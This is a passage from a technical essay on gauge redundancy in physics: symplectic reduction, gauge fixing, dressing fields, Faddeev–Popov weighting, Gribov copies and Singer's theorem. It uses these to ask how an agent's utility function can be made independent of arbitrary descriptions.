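which is 1 for an equilateral triangle, 0 for three particles in a line and between 0 and 1 otherwise. An equilateral triangle keeps its utility of 1 as it shrinks, and a line keeps its utility of 0, so nothing sensible can be said about the point where they meet. Adding a ruler would solve this for a triangle on a table. It would not help Barbour, because any ruler belongs to the universe whose size he regards as redundant.

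The future motion of N Newtonian particles depends on their momenta as well as their positions, and the *phase space* of both has 6N dimensions. Belot compares quotienting before and after adding the momenta. Quotienting the configurations first and then adding momenta for the relative positions gives 6N − 12 dimensions, while quotienting the phase space itself gives 6N − 6. The six extra dimensions describe the total momentum (three), the size of the total angular momentum (one) and its direction relative to the particles (two).

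On the smaller space, as in Leibniz's picture, two attracting particles that circle each other are in the same state as two at rest the same distance apart, so a utility function must assign them the same utility even though the second pair is about to collide. The larger space distinguishes these states. The two procedures agree only if the total momentum and angular momentum are zero, and the relational mechanics that Barbour and Bruno Bertotti published in 1982 allows only universes that meet this condition. Butterfield notes that the actual universe does not seem to rotate, so this restriction may well be adequate for cosmology, but it is no use to an agent that cares about whether a flywheel is spinning.

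### Symplectic reduction

The quotient of a phase space is not always a phase space. Two bodies on a line have a phase space with four coordinates, x₁, x₂, p₁ and p₂. If shifting both bodies by the same distance is redundant, the quotient has only three dimensions, but a phase space must have an even number because each position needs a momentum. Physicists therefore use *symplectic reduction*.

1. Find the conserved quantities that accompany the symmetry. By Noether's theorem, every continuous symmetry of the energy function has one. Shifts have total momentum and rotations have angular momentum. The *momentum map* J assigns these quantities to each state.
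2. Fix the value of J, usually at zero. The states with J = 0 make up the *constraint surface*.
3. Find the gauge orbits on that surface, which are the sets of states that the redundant transformations carry into one another.
4. Take the quotient of the surface by those orbits.

In the example, J is p₁ + p₂. Setting it to zero leaves three dimensions, and taking the quotient by shifts leaves two, with coordinates d = x₂ − x₁ and p = p₂. Each symmetry removes two dimensions, one through the constraint and one through the quotient.

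A phase space also carries a *symplectic form* ω, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of directions and turns an energy function into equations of motion. As Miyamoto (2019), in *Singular Symplectic Reduction*, recounts, Jerrold Marsden and Alan Weinstein showed in 1974 that the reduced space inherits one. If the group acts properly and freely, the quotient M₀ is a manifold with a unique symplectic form ω₀ such that

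π\*ω₀ = ι\*ω,

where ι places the constraint surface in the original phase space and the asterisk means "carried back to the surface". In words, ω₀ gives two directions in the quotient the same number that ω gave to the corresponding directions along the surface. In the example this makes p the momentum that belongs to d. An invariant energy function also passes to the reduced space, in the same way that U passes to Ū. An agent with an invariant utility can then both predict and evaluate without returning to the redundant coordinates.

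The constraint makes invariance easier to satisfy, because U has to be invariant only on the constraint surface. For instance, −d² + x₁(p₁ + p₂) depends on the origin in general but equals −d² wherever the total momentum is zero. The constraint also discards states, and whether that is acceptable depends on where the constraint came from. In electromagnetism the constraint is Gauss's law, which ties the electric field to the charges, and states that violate it cannot occur. No law requires a flywheel's angular momentum to be zero. An agent deciding whether to spin one is choosing between states with different values of J, and no single reduced space contains both, so the agent needs the quotient of the whole phase space, although that quotient is not itself a phase space.

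*Introduction to the BV-BFV formalism* (2019) cautions that the theorem does not apply as it stands to field theories, whose spaces of states have infinitely many dimensions. When the action is not free, the constraint surface and the quotient may also fail to be manifolds. *Stratified symplectic spaces and reduction* (Sjamaar and Lerman, 1991) proved that the reduced space is then still a union of symplectic manifolds, called *strata*. *Proper group actions and symplectic stratified spaces* (Bates and Lerman, 1994) extended this kind of result from compact groups, such as rotations, to all proper actions.

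### A particle in the plane with no angular momentum

The simplest singular case is a particle in a plane, with position q and momentum p, when rotations about the centre are redundant. Its angular momentum is J = q₁p₂ − q₂p₁. Three other quantities do not change under rotation:

a = |q|²,  b = |p|²,  c = q·p.

They satisfy ab = c² + J², which becomes ab = c² on the constraint surface J = 0. Since a and b cannot be negative, this equation describes half of a double cone, with its tip at a = b = c = 0.

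Each point of this cone corresponds to exactly one orbit. When J is zero, q and p lie along a common line, so q = xe and p = ye for some unit vector e. Then a = x², b = y² and c = xy, which determine x and y up to a change of sign in both. Changing both signs rotates q and p by half a turn, so (x, y) and (−x, −y) represent the same orbit. The reduced space is therefore the plane of pairs (x, y) with opposite points identified. One can make it from paper by cutting the plane along a line through the origin, keeping one half, and gluing the two halves of the cut edge together.

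*Geodesics on the Ellipsoid and Monodromy*, which derives the same cone in another problem, explains why the result is not a half-plane. The particle's distance r ≥ 0 from the centre and its radial momentum, which is negative when it moves inwards, together give a point in a half-plane. When the particle passes straight through the centre, its radial momentum changes sign, but its motion doesn't jump. The two signs therefore describe the same state at r = 0, and joining the matching points along that edge turns the half-plane into a cone.

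The tip is the state in which the particle rests at the centre. It is the only state that every rotation leaves unchanged, and it forms a stratum by itself. Sjamaar and Lerman showed that motion on a reduced space never leaves a stratum. So if all the forces on the particle come from a rotation-invariant energy function, even one that the agent can adjust over time, a particle that starts in any other state can approach the tip but never reach it.

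Any continuous function of a, b and c gives a continuous utility on the cone, including at the tip. The cone has no tangent plane at the tip, so we have to define what smooth means there. The natural definition calls a utility smooth if it comes from a smooth rotation-invariant function of q and p. By a theorem of Gerald Schwarz, these utilities are the smooth functions of a, b and c. The table gives three utilities, in units that let us add a and b.

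| Utility | What it rewards | Behaviour at the tip |
|---|---|---|
| −(a + b) | being close to rest at the centre | smooth |
| −√(a + b) | the same, on a different scale | continuous, with a corner |
| c/(a + b) | moving outwards | jumps, since values arbitrarily close to the tip range from −½ to ½ |

The utilities −(a + b) and −√(a + b) rank all states in the same order, so an agent's ranking of outcomes that are certain does not determine whether its utility is smooth. Smoothness does restrict how the agent can value small departures from the centre. An invariant utility takes the same value at (x, y) and (−x, −y), so if it is smooth in x and y, its slope at the centre must be zero, and small departures change it only in proportion to their squares. If the agent values each additional millimetre equally, however close the particle is to the centre, its utility must have a corner there.

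Which utilities count as smooth also depends on how we describe the cone. *Poisson geometry of certain moduli spaces* (1995) points out that a stratified space can support different smooth structures. The quantity a + b is smooth in the original description, but if we flatten the cone into a plane with coordinates a − b and 2c, it becomes the distance from the origin, √((a − b)² + 4c²), which is not differentiable there. So if we want derivatives, defining utility on the quotient still leaves us a convention to choose. The obvious choice is the smooth structure inherited from the original descriptions, but using it means relying on those descriptions again.

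Singular points also occur in realistic systems. *Birkhoff normal forms, Dirac brackets and symplectic reduction* (2026) considers a system of two links that can turn about the vertical axis. At zero angular momentum, the reduced space is singular where both links are vertical. Depending on the parameters, these singular points can be equilibria, and someone might give a controller the goal of balancing both links upright.

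Using a smaller group sometimes removes the singularities. *The N-Body Problem on Coadjoint Orbits* (2025) examines particles in space with a fixed non-zero angular momentum. It shows that if both rotations and reflections are redundant, the reduced space has cone-like singularities where the motion is confined to a plane, but if only rotations are redundant, the space is smooth. Reflections had a similar effect in the example of two bodies on a line, where they folded the line of differences into a half-line. A singularity can therefore come from a debatable choice of group, though this is not a reason to stop counting mirror images as the same.

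### Finding enough invariants

In practice, an agent computes invariants from the description it has, as we did with a, b and c. *Representational conventions and invariant structure* (Gomes, 2024) uses the standard notion of a *complete set* of invariants, in which any two different orbits differ in the value of at least one invariant. A complete set works like coordinates on the quotient, and any invariant utility is a function of it.

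For the planar particle, a, b and c are complete on the surface J = 0 but not on the whole phase space. A particle circling clockwise and its mirror image circling anticlockwise have the same a, b and c but opposite values of J, so J must be added to the set. A complete set usually has more members than the quotient has dimensions, and then its members must satisfy equations such as c² = ab. Cape, Herbig and Seaton (2015) work out relations of this kind for k particles in n dimensions in *Symplectic reduction at zero angular momentum*.

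Distances between particles have the same problem. There are N(N − 1)/2 of them, which exceeds the 3N − 6 dimensions of relative configuration once there are more than four particles. Five particles, for example, have ten distances but only nine dimensions. A utility function written directly in terms of distances might be highest when five particles are each exactly one metre from all the others, which is impossible in three dimensions. The function is invariant and well defined, but its apparent maximum is not a possible outcome. Distances can also leave out information, since they do not distinguish a left hand from a right hand.

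Gomes argues that a finite list of invariants is generally incomplete for fields, because a field has infinitely many degrees of freedom. He adds that a list long enough to be complete has to satisfy constraints that nobody can handle in practice. His example is two spacetime geometries written in different coordinates. We can show that they are the same by finding a change of coordinates that turns one into the other, or that they are different by finding an invariant that differs between them. If we find neither, we still don't know whether they are the same.

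This is a more serious problem for physics than for utility. An agent that values the area of a surface can compute it in whatever coordinates it has, without knowing whether two geometries are the same. An incomplete list of invariants does harm only if it misses a difference the agent cares about, though the agent's designers may not notice the omission.

Invariant coordinates can also complicate the physics. Butterfield reports that the energy function on a reduced space typically contains forces absent from the original. If the planar particle has a fixed angular momentum j and mass m, for example, its kinetic energy includes the term j²/(2mr²), which acts like a force pushing it away from the centre. He adds, following Belot, that the reduced theory can still be manageable. The ordinary law for the force on a charged particle, for instance, comes from reducing a theory in which the particle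 moves freely in five dimensions. Bradley and Weatherall doubt that a reduced theory exists in every case, and they know of no general recipe for constructing one.

Even after a successful quotient, it can be hard to extend the description to a larger system. Gomes (2021) argues in *Why gauge?* that physicists need redundancy to couple subsystems. For example, suppose four bodies lie on a line, and one agent describes two of them by their difference in position, d₁, while another agent describes the other two by their difference, d₂. Each description is complete for its own pair, but the relative positions of all four bodies take three numbers, and the missing one is the gap between the pairs. A utility function that rewards keeping the pairs apart therefore cannot be written in terms of d₁ and d₂. To define it, the agents would have to go back to the positions, put all four in a common coordinate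 system, and only then take the quotient.

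## Gauge fixing: evaluating one representative from each orbit

Gauge fixing avoids the quotient space by evaluating utility on one description from each orbit. Write [x] for the orbit of x. A gauge-fixing rule s sends each orbit to one of its own members, so that π(s([x])) = [x]. Any utility function U on descriptions then induces another,

Uₛ(x) = U(s([x])).

The induced utility Uₛ is always invariant because it depends only on the orbit. If U is already invariant, Uₛ equals U under every rule, and the rule only helps with calculation.

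In practice an agent has a description rather than an orbit, so it needs a *gauge condition*, an equation C(x) = 0 that only the chosen representatives satisfy. It finds a transformation g for which C(gx) = 0 and evaluates U at gx. Gomes requires that such a g exist for every x, since otherwise the condition would exclude some situations, and that it be unique. For bodies on a line, both requirements are met by placing the centre of mass at the origin, Σmᵢxᵢ = 0. The required shift is minus the position of the centre of mass. If someone adds t to every coordinate, the required shift falls by t and the agent arrives at the same coordinates as before.

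Several suitable transformations cause no problem if they all lead to the same representative, as they do when they differ only by members of a stabiliser. If they lead to different representatives, U may assign several values to one situation. For some groups, no continuous rule for choosing representatives exists.

### Three gauges for a charged field

For a charged field ψ and an electromagnetic potential A, each gauge transformation comes from a function θ of space and time. It multiplies ψ by exp(iqθ), where q is the field's charge, and subtracts the gradient of θ from A. Wallace describes several standard ways to fix the gauge, including these:

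- *Coulomb gauge.* Choose an inertial frame, so that A splits into a scalar V and a spatial vector **A**, and require ∇·**A** = 0. To reach this gauge, θ must solve ∇²θ = ∇·**A**, which has exactly one solution given suitable conditions at infinity.
- *Lorenz gauge.* Require the divergence of A over all four dimensions of spacetime to vanish. This condition has the same form in every inertial frame, but it fixes θ only up to a solution of the wave equation, so it needs a further condition on the fields at an initial time.
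- *Unitary gauge.* Require ψ to be real and positive everywhere. If ψ = ρ exp(iφ), then θ = −φ/q removes the phase. This puts no condition on A, but it breaks down where ψ is zero and has no phase.

A uniform magnetic field shows why Coulomb gauge needs its conditions at infinity. If the field has strength B and points along the z axis, both (0, Bx, 0) and (−By/2, Bx/2, 0) are potentials for it, and both have zero divergence. At the point x = 0, y = 1, the first potential is zero and the second has size B/2. A utility function that rewarded a small potential there would assign two scores to the same magnetic field. Requiring the potential to vanish at infinity excludes both potentials, since a uniform field does not weaken with distance.

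Physicists usually choose a gauge for convenience. Coulomb gauge clearly shows the electromagnetic field's independent degrees of freedom, Lorenz gauge simplifies relativistic calculations, and unitary gauge helps explain the Higgs mechanism, by which some particles acquire mass.

### Why a stated gauge gives an invariant description

Philosophers have often distrusted explanations given in a particular gauge, because these seem to mix physical facts with consequences of an arbitrary choice. Earman complained about popular accounts of the Higgs mechanism in which one field gains mass by "eating" another, writing that no genuine property can come from eating "descriptive fluff".

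Wallace replies that a description in a stated gauge is already gauge-invariant. Two fields have the same representative exactly when a gauge transformation relates them, so the representative is both a gauge-invariant and a complete descriptor.

The value of the potential at a point, with no gauge stated, does depend on the description. Its value *in Coulomb gauge* does not, and Wallace writes it explicitly in terms of the magnetic field **B**, which gauge transformations leave alone:

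**A**(**x**) = (1/4π) ∫ (∇ × **B**)(**x**′) / |**x** − **x**′| d³x′.

A height of 1.8 metres is a similar case. The number 1.8 depends on the unit, but being 1.8 metres tall is a fact about the person, not about anyone's choice of unit. Wallace's own objection to most gauges is that they are nonlocal. In this formula, the potential at one point depends on the magnetic field everywhere.

The same reasoning applies to utility. The distance of body 2 from the origin depends on the choice of coordinates unless the origin is set at the centre of mass. Fixing a gauge also doesn't limit which invariant utilities an agent can have, because completeness means that each one is a function of the representative.

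Berghofer and François (2024), in *Dressing vs. Fixing*, are less satisfied. They say that gauge fixing hides the gauge-dependent information instead of removing it, and that physicists must still check that their results do not depend on their choice of gauge. Wallace can accept the need for this check, because his argument shows that each gauge gives an invariant quantity but not that two gauges give the same one.

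### Different gauges, different preferences

Suppose three bodies of equal mass lie on a line whose origin is arbitrary. An agent can bring about outcome P, with positions (0, 4, 5), or outcome Q, with positions (0, 3, 0). The agent's utility function U is the distance of body 2 from the origin. The table compares two gauges.

| Gauge | P becomes | Utility of P | Q becomes | Utility of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
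| Body 1 at the origin | (0, 4, 5) | 4 | (0, 3, 0) | 3 |
| Centre of mass at the origin | (−3, 1, 2) | 1 | (−1, 2, −1) | 2 |

The agent prefers P in one gauge and Q in the other because one induced utility rewards distance from body 1 and the other rewards distance from the centre of mass. Both utilities are invariant, and neither contains a mistake.

In this example, the choice of gauge can make the induced utility equal to any non-negative invariant function W. For any distance, every orbit contains a description with body 2 that far from the origin, so we can choose the gauge that puts body 2 at position W. The induced utility is then W. An agent that has settled on U but not on a gauge therefore hasn't determined how to rank P and Q, or any other pair of outcomes.

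With other utility functions, the ranking depends less on the choice of gauge. Suppose an outcome is a point in the plane at distance r and angle α from a fixed centre, rotations are redundant, and U = r + 0.1 cos α. On each orbit, U ranges from r − 0.1 to r + 0.1, so an outcome more than 0.2 farther from the centre than another ranks higher in every gauge. In general, one outcome ranks above another in every gauge exactly when every value of U on its orbit exceeds every value of U on the other's.

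The induced utility is the same in all gauges only if U was already invariant. If U(x) and U(gx) differ, one gauge can use x as the representative and another can use gx, and the two gauges then assign that situation different utilities. Every utility function that needed a gauge to make it invariant therefore fails the test of gauge independence that physicists use. Someone who uses gauge fixing to repair a utility function has to defend the choice of gauge as part of the agent's values.

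### What could single out one gauge

In 1998 Maudlin used the name "ONE TRUE GAUGE" for the view that only one member of each orbit represents a possible state of the world. Jacobs mentions a stronger version, which treats the gauge condition as a law. If such a view were right, an agent could evaluate U on the one true representative and ignore the rest. Berghofer and François object that no experiment could identify that representative, and compare the idea to believing in one true coordinate system.

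*Gauge-underdetermination and shades of locality in the Aharonov-Bohm effect* (Mulder 2021) raises a related problem for the view that the potential is physically real. On that view, different gauges describe different states of affairs and so amount to different theories. An agent who held this view could value the potential as something real, but would have no evidence about how much of it there was.

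In *Ontological Clarity via Canonical Presentation*, Maudlin (2018) offers a method for making a theory's commitments explicit and advocates Coulomb gauge for electromagnetism. In *How to Choose a Gauge?*, Gomes and Butterfield (2021) argue separately that Coulomb gauge is special. They use the Hamiltonian form of the theory, which pairs the electric field with the vector potential much as momentum is paired with position.

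1. Any electric field that dies away at infinity splits into a Coulombic part, which is the gradient of some function f, and a radiative part with zero divergence. Gauss's law determines the Coulombic part from where the charges are at that moment.
2. The pairing between the Coulombic part and a potential **A** is ∫ ∇f·**A** d³x. Integrating by parts turns this into −∫ f ∇·**A** d³x.
3. This is zero for every f exactly when ∇·**A** = 0. A potential in Coulomb gauge is therefore one that has no pairing with the Coulombic part of the electric field.

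Gomes concludes that the choice of gauge is less arbitrary than physicists usually think, because this gauge corresponds to a natural division of the electric field.

The same integration by parts shows that Coulomb gauge minimizes ∫|**A**|² d³x within each orbit. The centre-of-mass gauge minimizes Σmᵢxᵢ². This suggests avoiding the choice of gauge by giving each situation the highest score that U assigns to any of its descriptions. The result is sensible for an agent that wants little kinetic energy, because the lowest kinetic energy in any frame is the energy relative to the centre of mass, one of the two replacements considered earlier. But if U is the distance of body 2 from an arbitrary origin, there is no highest score, and if U rewards having body 1 near the origin, every situation gets the maximum.

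Coulomb gauge also has a drawback for an agent that respects relativity. Observers in relative motion divide spacetime into space and time differently, so each has a different Coulomb gauge. A utility evaluated in one of these gauges may depend on the choice of frame, which reintroduces the kind of preferred frame the agent was trying to avoid. James Mattingly favours Lorenz gauge, which treats all inertial frames alike, but it is complete only with a further condition on the initial fields. Wallace gives the example of imposing the Coulomb condition at the initial time, which again singles out a frame.

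Wallace thinks we should use whichever gauge is most helpful for the purpose. To anyone who insists on asking which is most fundamental, he recommends unitary gauge, because it avoids the nonlocality of the others. But he notes that if ψ vanishes at infinity, unitary gauge assigns the same representative to states that differ by an overall phase factor, a difference he counts as physical. In that case, a utility evaluated in unitary gauge could not reward having the right phase relative to a neighbouring system. This problem disappears if ψ tends to a fixed non-zero value at infinity, because an overall change of phase would violate the boundary condition.

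Gomes thinks there are many good gauges. He compares them to different ways of picking out one person, who might be both the tallest woman in Sweden and the only person with certain fingerprints. In earlier work he called such choices "representational conventions". In *Representational schemes for theories with symmetry*, Gomes (2025) drops the word "convention" because it makes the choice sound more arbitrary than it is.

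This pluralism is reasonable for physics, where all gauges lead to the same predictions, but it can't help an agent choose between P and Q. The arguments for particular gauges don't help much either, since they concern what makes a theory clear or convenient. The centre of mass is a natural origin for studying how three bodies move, but an agent should measure from body 1 if body 1 is a fire and body 2 is a can of petrol.

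### Dressing

The list (−3, 1, 2) for outcome P can be read either as the bodies' positions in the coordinate system with the centre of mass at the origin, or as their displacements from the centre of mass, which are the same in every coordinate system. Physicists would call these displacements *dressed* positions.

A *dressing field* is a quantity, usually built from the original fields, that changes under a gauge transformation so as to cancel the change in those fields. For bodies on a line, it is minus the position of the centre of mass. For Lorenz gauge, it is the function θ that solves the gauge condition for a given A. If the gradient of α is first subtracted from A, the solution becomes θ − α, so applying it gives the same potential.

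Berghofer and François use this example to argue that dressing and gauge fixing are different operations. A gauge-fixed potential still belongs to its orbit and can be transformed further. Gauge transformations don't affect a dressed potential, so it belongs to another space, whose points match the chosen representatives one to one. They conclude that physicists who solve the Lorenz condition explicitly are dressing the potential without realising it. They attribute the opposing view, that there is no real difference, to Wallace, Gomes and others. Gomes does treat the two as closely connected, using the term "dressed field" for the representative that a gauge fixing selects.

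This disagreement doesn't affect the utility of P, because U receives the numbers −3, 1 and 2 either way. But dressing makes it easier to see what the agent values. A person can more easily endorse or reject "how far body 2 is from the centre of mass" than the technical-sounding "body 2's coordinate in centre-of-mass gauge". Paul Dirac gave a similar physical interpretation in 1955, when he described a dressed electron as an electron together with the Coulomb field around it.

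The distinction matters more in practice when dressing produces a new kind of object. One formulation of general relativity uses a *spin connection*, which records how local reference frames turn from place to place. Berghofer and François point out that dressing it with the field that describes those frames gives the *linear connection*, which takes values in a larger space. A utility function written for spin connections must be translated before it can be applied to linear connections.

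Dressing can sometimes translate an agent's utility function exactly into a redundant description. Stueckelberg's version of massive electromagnetism adds a field B to Proca's fields A. A gauge transformation with parameter θ subtracts the gradient of θ from A and μθ from B, where μ is the photon's mass. *Artificial vs Substantial Gauge Symmetries* (François, 2018) shows that B provides a dressing field. The combination A − (1/μ)∂B, where ∂B is the gradient of B, does not change under these transformations and obeys Proca's original theory. A utility function U(A) written for Proca's fields therefore becomes U(A − (1/μ)∂B). Imposing the gauge condition B = 0 and evaluating U(A) gives the same result.

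In this case there is a reason to prefer the gauge B = 0. U was written for a theory without the redundancy, and this gauge recovers the descriptions its author had in mind. Similarly, for bodies on a line, if the designers of U always measured from body 1 but forgot to say so, putting body 1 at the origin recovers what they meant. Evidence about how people wrote a utility function is probably a better guide to the right gauge than anything in the physics.

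### Expected utility and the Faddeev–Popov factor

An invariant utility has the same value in every gauge, but an agent can still calculate its expected value wrongly. Suppose a dart lands on a disc of radius 1, with equal areas equally likely, and rotations about the centre are redundant. The orbits are circles. Let the utility be the dart's distance r from the centre. A thin ring at distance r has area 2πr dr, and the whole disc has area π, so the ring has probability 2r dr. The expected utility is

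∫₀¹ r · 2r dr = 2/3.

We can fix the gauge by rotating every point onto a single radius. The representatives form a line segment of length 1. An agent that treated all points of this segment as equally likely would calculate an expected utility of 1/2, ignoring that larger circles contain more of the disc.

The error also depends on the gauge. We could replace the straight radius with a semicircle that runs from the centre to the edge and has a radius as its diameter, since it also meets every circle exactly once. Treating equal lengths of the semicircle as equally likely gives an expected distance of 2/π, or about 0.64. Offered a choice between the dart and a guaranteed distance of 0.6, the agent would refuse the dart if it used the straight radius and accept it if it used the semicircle, even though its utility function is invariant.

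Ludvig Faddeev and Victor Popov published the general correction in 1967. Let C(x) = 0 be a gauge condition that picks out one description from each orbit. The *Faddeev–Popov factor* Δ(x) measures how quickly C changes when a small transformation moves a representative x away from the chosen set. With several conditions and several directions of transformation, it is the absolute value of a determinant,

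Δ(x) = |det ∂C(gx)/∂g|, evaluated where g does nothing.

If the transformations preserve volume, as rotations do, and the probability density p and the utility U are both invariant, then

∫ p(x) U(x) dx = Vol(G) ∫ p(x) U(x) δ(C(x)) Δ(x) dx.

The delta function δ restricts the integral on the right to the representatives, and Vol(G) is the size of the group, which is 2π for rotations of the plane.

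If the straight radius lies along the horizontal axis to the right of the centre, C is the vertical coordinate. Rotating the point (r, 0) by a small angle ε raises it by rε, so Δ = r. The density p is 1/π, so the right-hand side is 2π ∫₀¹ (1/π) · r · r dr = 2/3. For the semicircle, the corresponding factor per unit of length is r√(1 − r²), and the answer is again 2/3.

In quantum field theory the group is so large that its volume is infinite. Berghofer and François explain that the *path integral*, which sums contributions from all possible fields, diverges because it counts physically identical fields repeatedly. Physicists therefore restrict it to one representative per orbit, and the Faddeev–Popov factor provides the correct weights. In Coulomb gauge for electromagnetism, a small θ changes ∇·**A** by −∇²θ whatever **A** is, so every field receives the same factor, which cancels when averages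 are computed. The factor is also constant in the centre-of-mass gauge for bodies on a line, since a shift by t always changes Σmᵢxᵢ by t times the total mass. In the theories of the nuclear forces, the factor generally varies from field to field, so leaving it out would give wrong answers.

Correct weights do not make a gauge-dependent utility agree across gauges. If the agent values the dart's horizontal coordinate instead of its distance r from the centre, and the semicircle's diameter lies along the horizontal axis, the induced utility is r for the straight radius and r² for the semicircle. The correctly weighted expected utilities are then 2/3 and 1/2.

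The factor also takes the probabilities of the descriptions as given. If a dart is equally likely to land in any two regions of equal area, the expected distance is 2/3. If a machine instead chose the distance r uniformly between 0 and 1 and then placed the dart at a random angle, the expected distance would be 1/2.

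## When no continuous choice of representative exists

A gauge-fixing rule s is a *right inverse* of the quotient map π, meaning that π∘s is the identity on orbits. A right inverse always exists if s can be discontinuous, but often there is no continuous one, even when the quotient is a smooth space.

If s is discontinuous, the induced utility Uₛ can be discontinuous too. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) show in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that Uₛ is continuous for every continuous U exactly when s is continuous. If the representative jumps somewhere, at least one of its coordinates jumps. The function that reads off that coordinate is continuous on descriptions, so an agent might use it as U, and Uₛ would then jump as well. For some other choices of U, Uₛ may still be continuous.

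### Whole turns of a dial

Suppose a real number x describes how far a dial has turned, and whole turns are redundant, so x and x + n describe the same situation for every integer n. The integers act freely and properly on the line, so the quotient is a smooth manifold, in this case a circle. It has many smooth utility functions, such as cos 2πx, but no continuous gauge fixing.

1. Suppose s is a continuous right inverse from the circle to the line. Travel once round the circle. The representatives trace a closed path on the line, starting and ending at the same number.
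2. Every closed path on the line can shrink to a point, by sliding each number on it steadily towards the starting number.
3. Apply π to each stage of this shrinking. Because π∘s is the identity, the result is a continuous shrinking of the original trip round the circle.
4. That is impossible. The number of times a loop winds round the circle is an integer, which a continuous deformation cannot change. It is 1 for the trip and 0 for a point.

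The usual rule keeps the fractional part of x, which drops from almost 1 to 0 as the dial completes a turn. With U(x) = x, an agent would give up nearly a whole unit of utility to stop the dial just before it completes the turn. If the rule instead keeps x between −½ and ½, the jump occurs at the half turn.

### Gribov copies

Yang–Mills theories, which describe the nuclear forces, replace the phase factor of electromagnetism with a matrix g(x) at each point, usually from the group SU(N) of N × N unitary matrices with determinant 1. These matrices do not commute, so the group is *non-abelian*. A gauge transformation changes the potential by

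A → gAg⁻¹ − (∇g)g⁻¹.

The equation for reaching Coulomb gauge, which had one solution for electromagnetism, is now nonlinear, and Vladimir Gribov showed in 1978 that it can have several. Physicists call two potentials on the same orbit that satisfy the same gauge condition *Gribov copies*. Singer's *Some Remarks on the Gribov Ambiguity* (1978) recounts Gribov's finding that, for SU(2), Coulomb gauge meets the orbit of the zero potential a second time, far from zero. According to *Gribov Ambiguity* (2019), Gribov argued from static, spherically symmetric potentials.

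Copies can also lie arbitrarily close together. Pereira (2026), in *The Gribov problem on the horizon*, derives the condition for this in Landau gauge, the version of Coulomb gauge that uses all four dimensions. A small transformation with parameter α changes A by −Dα, where D is a derivative that itself contains A. If A satisfies the gauge condition, its neighbour does too when

−∂·(Dα) = 0.

The operator acting on α is the *Faddeev–Popov operator*, whose determinant supplies the weight Δ. In electromagnetism it is −∂² for every potential, and the equation has no non-trivial solution that vanishes at infinity. In Yang–Mills theory it has an extra term proportional to A. Near A = 0 this term is too small to produce such a solution, which is why calculations with weak fields succeed. For stronger fields it can produce one, and Singer proved that every direction from the starting potential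 eventually leads to a point where the gauge condition is tangent to an orbit.

Forbidding large gauge transformations would not remove the problem. In *Gribov Ambiguity Without Topological Charge* (1979), Henyey constructed pairs of copies in Coulomb gauge that fall off faster than 1/r and have no topological charge. In *More (thoughts on) Gribov copies* (1992), van Baal confirms that the transformation between them can be smoothly deformed into the identity. It is therefore a small transformation, which even Wallace counts as a mere change of description.

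### Singer's theorem

Coulomb gauge might simply be a bad choice. Singer showed that every other continuous choice fails too, under these hypotheses:

- Space at a fixed time is a three-dimensional sphere S³, or spacetime is a four-dimensional sphere S⁴. This covers flat space when the conditions at infinity allow one to add a single point there.
- The gauge group is SU(N) with N at least 2. Singer says that the results hold for any compact, connected, semi-simple group.
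- The potentials are smooth, and every smooth gauge transformation counts as redundant. The conclusion also holds if only those equal to the identity at one chosen point count, which was Gribov's condition at infinity.

The proof is shortest in the version with a chosen point, and *Comments on the Gribov Ambiguity* sets it out in a few lines.

1. A straight line joins any two potentials A and B, since (1 − t)A + tB is also a potential. The space of potentials is therefore in one piece, and every loop or higher-dimensional sphere in it can shrink to a point.
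2. A gauge transformation that is the identity at the chosen point and leaves some potential unchanged must be the identity everywhere. So the group acts freely.
3. Suppose a continuous gauge fixing existed. Each potential would then correspond to exactly one pair, consisting of its orbit and the transformation that carries the representative to it. The space of potentials would be the product of the space of orbits and the group.
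4. The group would therefore also have to be in one piece, with every loop and sphere in it shrinkable.
5. On S³ it is in infinitely many pieces. Each transformation is a map from S³ to SU(N), and such maps have an integer winding number that no continuous path can change.

The same steps give a second proof for the dial, because the line is connected but the integers are not. On S⁴, the group of SU(2) gauge transformations has two connected components. For SU(N) with larger N, the group is connected but contains loops that cannot be shrunk to a point.

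The full group is harder to handle because some potentials have larger stabilisers than others. Singer removes these potentials and shows that spheres in the remaining space can still be shrunk to a point. He then divides the group by the N constant matrices that leave every potential unchanged, and finds loops or spheres in the resulting group that cannot be shrunk to a point.

*Gauge fixing, families index theory, and topological features of the space* describes similar obstructions on a four-dimensional torus. Soloviev (1989), in *Strengthening of Singer's result on absence of global gauge fixing*, proved that the redundancy cannot be reduced to any finite-dimensional group, so no continuous condition leaves only finitely many transformations, such as a change of sign, undetermined.

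Dropping Singer's hypotheses can make gauge fixing possible again. For potentials on three-dimensional space with no conditions at infinity, one can require A₁ = 0 everywhere, A₂ = 0 on the plane x₁ = 0, and A₃ = 0 on the line x₁ = x₂ = 0. This leaves only a constant transformation to fix. The transformation that reaches this gauge generally has no single limit at infinity, so the rule does not carry over to the sphere.

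Electromagnetism on flat space also has a continuous gauge fixing, because its gauge group is abelian and Coulomb gauge works under suitable conditions at infinity. But an abelian group does not guarantee that one exists. Suppose one direction of space is a circle of length L. The function θ = 2πx/(qL) then gives a phase factor exp(iqθ) that returns to its starting value after one circuit, and the transformation lowers a constant potential in that direction by 2π/(qL). These potentials behave like the dial readings, so no continuous gauge fixing exists.

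The theorem also assumes smooth classical fields. *Geometry of the physical phase space in quantum gauge models* extends it to some rougher fields but warns that typical quantum fields in four dimensions are not continuous, and Singer's argument relies on continuity.

### The Gribov region and the fundamental modular region

The integral ∫|A|², which Coulomb gauge minimises in electromagnetism, can have many stationary points on one Yang–Mills orbit, and all of them satisfy the gauge condition. Gribov proposed keeping only the potentials for which the Faddeev–Popov operator is positive. These form the *Gribov region*, and each is a local minimum of the integral. The region is convex and bounded in every direction. Dell'Antonio and Zwanziger (1991), in *Every Gauge Orbit Passes Inside the Gribov Horizon*, proved that every orbit meets it, so restricting a theory to the region loses no situations.

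However, some orbits meet it more than once. A stricter condition keeps only the absolute minimum on each orbit, which gives the *fundamental modular region*. This set is also convex, and strictly smaller. Dell'Antonio and Zwanziger expected it to contain one potential per orbit, since they saw no systematic reason for ties. Van Baal argued that ties do occur on its boundary, and that the tied points must be identified to recover the true space of orbits.

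His example is SU(2) theory in a box of side L with opposite faces joined. Constant potentials of one type depend on three numbers C₁, C₂ and C₃, and gauge transformations can add 2π to any of them. The Gribov region ends where one of these numbers reaches ±2π. The potential with C₁ = 1.5π is inside the region, but so is its copy with C₁ = −0.5π, which has a smaller ∫|A|². In the fundamental modular region each number lies between −π and π, and the copies at C₁ = π and C₁ = −π have equal ∫|A|². The chosen representative jumps there, as it did for the dial.

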